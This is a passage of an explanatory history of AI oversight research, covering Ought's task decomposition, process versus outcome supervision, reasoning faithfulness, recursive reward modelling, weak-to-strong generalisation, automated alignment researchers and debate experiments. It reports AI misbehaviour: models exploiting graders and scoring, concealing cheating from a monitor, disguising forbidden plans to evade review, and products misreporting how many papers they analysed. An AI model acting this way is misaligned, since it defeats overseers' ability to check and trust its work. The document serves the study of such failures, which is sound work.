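Medical researchers often ask whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people treating them knew who was receiving the real treatment. To help answer this, Elicit could check whether the trial used a placebo by checking each paragraph of the paper for a mention of one. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought built and improved such procedures.

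Elicit's original method ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to a language model, which answered from that paragraph alone. It correctly judged 34 of 48 trials on whether they used a placebo. All 14 mistakes happened because the ranking failed to select the paragraph that most clearly showed that the trial used one.

Ought's developers replaced this with a procedure modelled on how they read papers. One branch listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. Another branch applied the placebo question to each paragraph separately and combined the answers. A final step compared the two branches.

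One of the papers described a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. The first branch found a group that received a placebo, but the model wrongly concluded that participants could tell the groups apart, so the branch returned "unclear". The second branch, which worked paragraph by paragraph, found a sentence explaining that the placebo came in identical bottles with identical labels. It returned "yes", which was also the final answer. By inspecting each step, the developers discovered that the first branch made this mistake whenever it found a possible placebo, and that the second branch accounted for almost all of the improvement.

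Ought used the name "iterated decomposition" for this cycle of running a procedure, finding the step that failed and improving it. It tried the method on several kinds of question and got the following results on papers it had held back for testing.

| Question | Number tested | Original method | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
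| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did the trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, but they provide only modest support for factored cognition. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" answered the first question correctly 94 percent of the time, getting only two fewer trials right than the full procedure. It did much worse at describing the placebo, scoring 10 percent compared with the full procedure's 65 percent.

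For the last four questions, most of the improvement came from choosing better paragraphs and showing the model worked examples. Extra steps did not reliably help. On the question about adherence to treatment, better selection raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent, but adding a step that discarded redundant paragraphs lowered it to 54 percent. Selection mattered so much partly because the model could handle only 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, at a time. Later models can read a whole paper at once, which removes some of the need for the procedure.

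Ought's developers also had the correct answers throughout, and used them to find faulty steps and choose the best procedure. The study therefore shows that visible steps make a system easier to repair, but not that people can build a good procedure when nobody knows the right answer. Reppert and colleagues expected that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

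### Two studies of mathematics

DeepMind and OpenAI tested a different form of process supervision. Each had a single model write out its reasoning and gave feedback on the individual steps, instead of building a system from separate parts. Both used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on school arithmetic problems. They gave one version five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and they trained another to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also trained graders, called reward models, to score solutions. An outcome grader learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, while a process grader learned from people's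 judgements of whether the steps so far were correct.

| How the model trained | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| On its own solutions that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions, chosen by an outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| By imitation, then on steps chosen by a process grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

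Training on results alone produced almost as many right answers as training the model to imitate people, and needed only a few tokens of human-written answer per problem rather than hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. In one solution, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because the people who checked the solutions often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows would be 7.9 and 4.8 percent if only errors that both checkers found were counted, and 31.7 and 18.0 percent if errors that either checker found were counted.

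The outcome grader was surprisingly good at judging steps. Its scores matched people's step-by-step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

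OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, drawn from a collection called MATH, and models based on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process grader learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution:

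score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single doubtful step can therefore give a whole solution a low score. When the process grader chose the best of many attempts at each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome grader and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

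The two large graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback varied. The large process grader stood in for the human labellers. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data they tried.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 labelled steps for its process grader, about one-eightieth of OpenAI's total. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that the difference appears as the number of step labels grows. Harder problems probably widened the difference. When most attempts contain an error, learning where an attempt first went wrong is much more informative than learning that it failed.

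The laboratories also measured different things. DeepMind trained models to solve problems, while OpenAI compared graders without using them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues hoped developers would adopt process supervision because it improved performance as well as safety. Their results made this plausible for choosing among finished solutions, but did not show what would happen if a model were trained for a long time to score well with a process grader.

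### What reasoning models learn from

Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, became the leading kind of language model in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained one, R1. For mathematics and programming, a program checked the final answer or ran the code, and the model earned a reward if the result was right. It earned another for putting its reasoning in the required format, but nobody graded the individual steps.

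DeepSeek had tried process graders and given them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether it was correct, and they reported that models learned to exploit the grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned step grader is a model that can be fooled, so it brings back a weakness that automatic checks on answers had removed. It proposes having a program check each step instead, which is possible only where the requirements for a step can be stated precisely.

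An early version of R1 switched between languages in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance, contrary to the hope that readable reasoning would improve results.

In June 2026 Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that models were still trained on outcomes. He and Byun had feared this in 2022. The clearest successes of this training, however, came in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for such cases. Those successes are much weaker evidence that it would work for long-range forecasts or policy advice, the tasks for which Ought had wanted process supervision.

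### Whether the written steps can be trusted

Reasoning models produce pages of text that resemble the visible steps Ought wanted. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that such text need not match the calculations inside the network. Reppert and colleagues explained that in a system built from separate calls, if one call writes some reasoning and another has to answer from that reasoning alone, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. When a single model writes both, it may have reached the answer some other way.

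Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. Both models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the results show that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

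A model needs very little reasoning to follow a hint like that. When METR researchers used hints that were hard to decipher, the model's written steps almost always showed that it had used them. The written steps are therefore more useful for catching dangerous plans, which would usually be complicated, than for catching a simple bias.

Grading a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more of the cheating when it read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the cheating model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Process supervision was supposed to prevent models from gaming their feedback, but a model can also game feedback that depends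 on how its reasoning reads.

Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where the reasoning and the final answer of open-weight models diverge, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) addresses how to quantify faithfulness. For now, the written steps are useful evidence about what a model is doing, particularly on long tasks, but steps that show no problems do not prove that the model reasoned as it wrote.

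### The spin-off, and Elicit in 2026

In September 2023 Elicit became an independent public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of the staff joined the new company. Evans, Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members with no financial interest in the new company, made the decision. They argued that a company could raise the money Elicit needed to grow. Elicit announced $9 million in initial investment and said more than 200,000 researchers used it every month.

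Ought kept little besides a stake in Elicit. Its board expected minimal activity for the next few years, and said that Ought might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Ought had done more than any other organisation to test factored cognition with people, and it stopped doing research less than six years after its first large grant.

Elicit originally led every user through the same sequence of searching, screening and summarising papers. In spring 2025 the company began rebuilding it around AI agents, which can plan their own work, and designed a small programming language for the agents to use. An agent might write a program that screens 10,000 papers for relevance and then extracts data from those that pass. Ordinary software runs the program, so every paper goes through the same steps. By June 2026 Elicit's customers included seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies.

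Stuhlmüller illustrated the purpose of this design with an informal test. He asked several AI products to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. He got replies admitting that the products had not done the job. He blamed training on outcomes, because a report that falsely claims to cover 100 papers looks as good as one that does cover them to someone who does not check. His company sells a product meant to fix this problem, and one trial is weak evidence of how often it happens, but the failure is the kind he and Byun had predicted.

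Elicit's remedy is narrower than Ought's 2022 proposal, which was for people to understand and supervise each component. In the current system, a model often splits up the work, and other models trained on outcomes carry out the pieces. The software can guarantee that a model received every paper and answered the question about it, but users still have to check whether the model read the paper correctly.

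## AI-assisted human judgement at the large laboratories, 2021 to 2026

Ought and Elicit tried to make the steps a system took visible. The large laboratories mostly let a model work in whatever way scored best, and looked for ways to help people judge the result. They kept amplification's idea of an overseer with AI assistants, but usually dropped the tree of small questions.

### Recursive reward modelling

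The plan behind much of this work came from a DeepMind paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published in November 2018, a month after OpenAI announced iterated amplification. The paper started from a method that already worked on simple tasks. A person gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the system to score well with the reward model. This fails once the person can no longer tell good work from bad. Recursive reward modelling therefore gives the person assistants trained in earlier rounds. An unaided person trains A₁, which then helps the person evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

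Suppose developers want a system that writes fantasy novels. Someone would have to read every draft to grade it, which is slow and expensive. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants first. Developers then train the novel-writing system end to end on the verdict about the finished book, without dividing up the writing or inspecting how the system does it.

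In the 2018 amplification experiments, the model learned to reproduce answers that a team had built up from subquestions, so the team's reasoning set the standard. Recursive reward modelling, by contrast, only requires people to recognise a good result, so the system can find methods that no person would have thought of. Leike and colleagues expected imitating expert reasoning to produce systems that are easier to interpret and trust but might not be economically competitive.

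The two methods are still closely related. The DeepMind paper describes its proposal as a kind of iterated amplification, and Christiano agreed that it fitted his framework, though he thought its developers had arrived at it mostly independently. The proposal also resembles Ought's move in March 2019 from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of evaluating them.

The method depends on results being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since a bare "yes" contains nothing to evaluate, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. The assistants also have to cover every aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether a novel's plot makes sense, the system writing it can produce an incoherent plot without lowering its score. It was an open question whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger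 ones in the next system.

### Summarising novels in pieces

Jan Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he and Christiano managed the team that ran the closest thing to a large test of iterated amplification with a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 that could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. If each round shortens the text tenfold, 100,000 words become 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book as context.

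People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to provide a reward for reinforcement learning. They judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it in the tree, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the lowest. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

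To test the result, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 percent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

In the experiment, the model generalised well from short passages to complete books, but further training on tasks higher in the tree, which iterated amplification relies on for progress, brought no improvement. Training on only the first ten or so passages and the summary that joined them worked about as well as training on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Whole-book summaries also received lower ratings than any of the separate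 steps, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through many small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had had the same difficulty with film reviews, where the decisive evidence was often spread through the text.

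The study left out two parts of the 2018 scheme. A fixed program split the tasks, so the model never learned to choose subquestions. The study also skipped the final distillation into a model that could summarise a book in one step. Such a model would have needed a much larger reading window and saved little computation, since most of the work was at the lowest level. The study therefore tested whether people can train a model through a tree of tasks, but not whether the resulting model can be the starting point for training a more capable one.

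The book-summarising work also gave OpenAI a practical reason to train models with rewards rather than by imitation alone. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 examples, and people could make comparisons three times as fast as they could write examples. In 2023 Christiano said his main regret about this line of work was doing it too early, with GPT-3. Later, better models could read a whole novel at once, so summarising one no longer required breaking it into parts.

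### Models that criticise their own work

William Saunders, whose idea of writing out arguments in advance had shaped Ought's film-review study, also moved to OpenAI. There he worked with Jeff Wu, Leike and others on a simpler form of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model both to answer questions about a text and to point out flaws in the answers. One text was a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The answer described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned the game.

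In the main experiment, people read short summaries and listed as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model. Those with help found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. To check whether people were accepting bad criticisms because a model suggested them, the team also asked writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. People working alone found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those with help. The share of criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed, at 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it.

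This is direct evidence that a model can help people supervise work as good as its own. But the help was only one level deep, and people who received it still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model had learned to write critiques by imitating human critics. Reinforcement learning might make such help less effective by teaching models to write answers whose flaws are harder to explain.

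Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect flaws that it did not report. They had it write several answers, and the best was then chosen in two ways. In one, the model directly estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. On the summaries, choosing by the direct estimates gave better answers, so the model could detect some flaws that its critiques failed to communicate. The difference showed no clear sign of shrinking in larger models.

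This gap is a small, measurable version of the problem in the ELK report, where a system has information that a diamond is gone but does not disclose it. People could understand the flaws here once somebody explained them, so better training might close the gap. But assistants' omission of information they have limits recursive reward modelling even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

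Researchers can test how well people and models supervise a system only if somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, later a co-author of the ELK report, proposed a method that meets this condition, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the results.

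Anthropic tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which gave people a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

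| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, with its best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The assistant clearly helped, and the participants developed a simple form of factored cognition on their own. Several found it best to ask for individual facts and definitions before asking the whole question. They also asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not defend its earlier answers. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

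The result is weaker evidence about whether participants could evaluate the model's claims. They saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a superhuman system could not. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well alone, which left four people per task. On the exam questions, the groups' combined votes were right only 81 percent of the time when their confidence reached the maximum of 99 percent.

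Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. On the exam questions, people who continued past one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have answered whatever they already knew and accepted the model's word for the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this could take them. Someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the others will score about 57 percent, which matches the unaided participants. If that person instead accepts the answers of a model that is right 57 percent of the time, as this one was with plain prompting, the expected score is

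0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This is the score that people achieved with the model. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions the person cannot answer, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a person and a model together can beat either one alone, even if the person never notices a mistake by the model. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

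Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with harder questions and a version of GPT-4, telling participants it was usually but not always right. They found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried, though showing people arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In the second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Giving people an assistant and time to check its work is therefore not enough to make them good overseers; the method also has to help them most when the assistant is wrong.

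### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI made AI-assisted supervision part of a much larger plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date, to be used over four years. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within those four years. It planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment work as a person, then run it at large scale to work out how to align more powerful systems.

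To train this researcher, OpenAI wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to understand how models generalise from that supervision to tasks nobody can supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside models. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed the commitment of resources but objected that the plan did not make the hard parts of the problem easier.

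The safety case for iterated amplification required HCH, an imaginary person who can consult endless copies of themselves, to give good answers. In an online discussion of OpenAI's plan, Christiano pointed out that Leike's case for recursive reward modelling depended on a contest between attack and defence rather than on HCH being good. Leike described the contest as a question of whether a smart system could sneak malicious code past a motivated person who had help from a similarly smart AI system.

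This claim was much easier to investigate, because researchers can plant flaws in a program or a summary and count how many a person with an assistant finds, whereas nobody can run HCH. It also only had to hold up to the level of a good human researcher, because the automated researchers would then look for something better. HCH had to give good answers to questions far beyond that level.

But Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments had shown that the contest has no guaranteed winner. When a reader asked whether that result had caused researchers to lose interest in amplification and debate, Leike replied that he did not understand why it had changed people's minds so much. He had never seen a good reason to think that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would work at every level of ability, and he did not expect hidden errors to be a big obstacle for some time on the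 tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. He thought outsiders had heard little about the work because researchers were tired of toy tasks and experiments with only human participants, and models were not yet good enough for much beyond writing critiques.

Christiano agreed with part of this. He thought obfuscated arguments were a large part of what would stop these methods from scaling indefinitely, but he saw little sign that they were a practical problem for supervising systems only modestly better than people. In his view, research on decomposition had mostly run into "more boring practical issues". He also thought that decomposition methods remained a core part of the default approach at all the laboratories, and that it made sense to emphasise them less elsewhere because the work benefits from large models.

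The two men differed over what people should evaluate. Christiano was more inclined to have people assess a proposed action before anyone carries it out. He thought Leike saw a larger role for letting systems run experiments and then judging the results. Assessing proposals puts a developer at a disadvantage when the AI system can predict consequences that its overseers cannot, while judging results gives a sufficiently capable system an incentive to take control of whatever measures them. Christiano thought neither problem was serious in 2023 and expected real systems to use a mixture of the two approaches, which developers could adjust as evidence came in.

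The same reader asked whether a laboratory should have stronger theoretical foundations before it tried to build a human-level researcher within four years. If the alignment method failed, the company would have, or nearly have, such a system and no way to align it. That objection applies to the whole strategy of testing supervision on current models and improving it as they become more capable. Christiano's own research put theory first, but it had not produced a complete method by then either.

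### Strong students with weak teachers

The Superalignment team's first research paper, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported that December, took a different approach from amplification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) left the supervisor weak and tested how much a stronger model could still learn. The researchers had a small model label examples and trained a much larger one on those labels, mistakes included. The small model stood in for people, and the large one for a system more capable than people. Wu was one of the primary authors.

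The large model may simply copy the small one's mistakes. But if it already understands the task from its earlier training, imperfect labels may be enough to show it which task its trainers have in mind. To measure this, the team compared three scores: the weak supervisor's, the student's after training on the weak labels, and the score that the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

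PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

When supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, and no single method worked on every task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this caution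 with theory and experiments. It attributes the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the choice of training objective, and recommends stopping training before the strong model fits the weak labels too closely.

The comparison with human supervisors has two weaknesses, both of which Burns and colleagues acknowledged. First, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas no superhuman system will have superhuman work in its training data. Second, GPT-4 had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, while a future system will probably have learned a lot about how people make them. Copying the supervisor's errors may then be much easier, so the experiment made this failure, which the ELK report calls the human simulator, artificially unlikely to appear.

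The team had little time to take this work further. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Saunders had already resigned in February. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions on its own. These events reflect badly on OpenAI's commitment to the plan, but they are not evidence of whether the research would have worked.

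### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Leike took the plan for an automated alignment researcher with him when he joined Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he wrote that such a researcher was "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of his colleagues' research code. He thought people had to build a system that was as good as they were at alignment research and that they could trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves.

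Leike also reported that Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research for much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear standard of success, and had made little progress. His best guess was that the tasks for which the company had reliable labels did not benefit from more reasoning, so methods that help people reason could not improve results on them. Alignment research is itself a hard task with no clear standard of success, and his answer was to start with the parts that a program can score, including weak-to-strong generalisation.

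*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, followed that strategy. Anthropic published it in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each copy had its own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server any number of times and receive a PGR score each time. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak model had half a billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

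Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat answers people prefer. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Small differences in their starting instructions mattered a great deal, because agents that all began from the same point soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

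The best methods did not always transfer to other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most successful one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not applied it well, but also noted that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

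The agents exploited the scoring too. In the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the programming task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions did not solve the problem, because at any practical limit the agents used their submissions more carefully.

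In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used many scores instead of one. They covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train a small open model not to do it. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate monitor checked that the code did not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

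Between three and five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result that the method had covered. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method covers 0.9 of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

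An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score at all. This requirement mattered because agents that worked on a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

The best methods covered between 26 and 96 percent of the distance, depending on the failure. All ten top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the ones the researchers selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents covered 85 percent of the distance, while the human proposals averaged 20 percent.

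The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not treat it as a direct comparison. But they also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and those runs did no better than 30 others that chose their own direction. People's remaining contribution was choosing what to measure.

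Scores for following instructions fell under all ten of the best methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Those methods still passed the study's test of general ability because it was too small to detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. None of the best methods reported in the study came from confirmed cheating.

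The last experiment came closest to the Superalignment plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. Anthropic cautioned that such audits are only a proxy for how models behave in use, and that nobody had tested whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

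In iterated amplification, each generation also helped to train a better one, but the standard was the overseer's judgement. Here the standard came from benchmarks and audits, some of which relied on other language models to grade the answers. A reader of Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same poor judgement about which results are worth reporting or which patterns look important. Small decisions like these occur throughout a research project, so people cannot check them separately.

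Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because a benchmark could show whether a method worked. They contrasted these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where people judging an automated researcher's work could miss its errors. They also warned that rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmarks, so the agents have no measure of progress.

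## Debate after 2022: what judges gained and what theory repaired

Anthropic's automated researchers relied on benchmarks to judge whether a method worked, whereas debate is meant for tasks that have no benchmark. After 2021, debate attracted more research than amplification, even though obfuscated arguments are a problem for both methods.

The reasons were largely practical. Amplification depends on good ways of splitting questions, which Ought had found hard to get from people. Debate leaves the splitting to the models. Reinforcement learning can also use the judge's verdict directly as a reward, so debate fits the way laboratories already train models on human feedback.

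*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that drafts laws. Robert Moses never held elected office, but he gained enormous power in New York by putting a few key phrases in bills that legislators passed without realising what those phrases gave him. To catch a model doing the same, expert lawyers would have to read every line of every draft. If a rival model with Moses's skill pointed out the phrases, a person would only need to judge those.

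Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, took the idea with him through several jobs. He led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its alignment team ran a £30 million research programme, the Alignment Project, and worked on the theory of debate with researchers at Google DeepMind. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of that team and of Timaeus, an alignment theory group, were starting a non-profit called Sequent. Now named Resolution, it lists debate and amplification among the areas it wants to study. Its first funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had funded Ought. Resolution has a $108 million grant and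 could receive another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power.

### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments of this period, which used the same QuALITY story questions as Anthropic's 2022 study, were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any quotations or arguments they were given. They did best with the quotations alone. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments.

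The writers had not replied to each other, which might have explained the result. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added rebuttals, and 16 judges with good records had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly. Those who also saw arguments answered 72.8 percent correctly before reading the rebuttals and 72.2 percent afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant.

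One question was about what mainly concerned an alien ship. The ship's machine mentions its "masters", and the dishonest writer claimed these were probably bounty hunters. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That is true, but a judge who has only skimmed the story cannot easily confirm that something is missing from it. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with film reviews.

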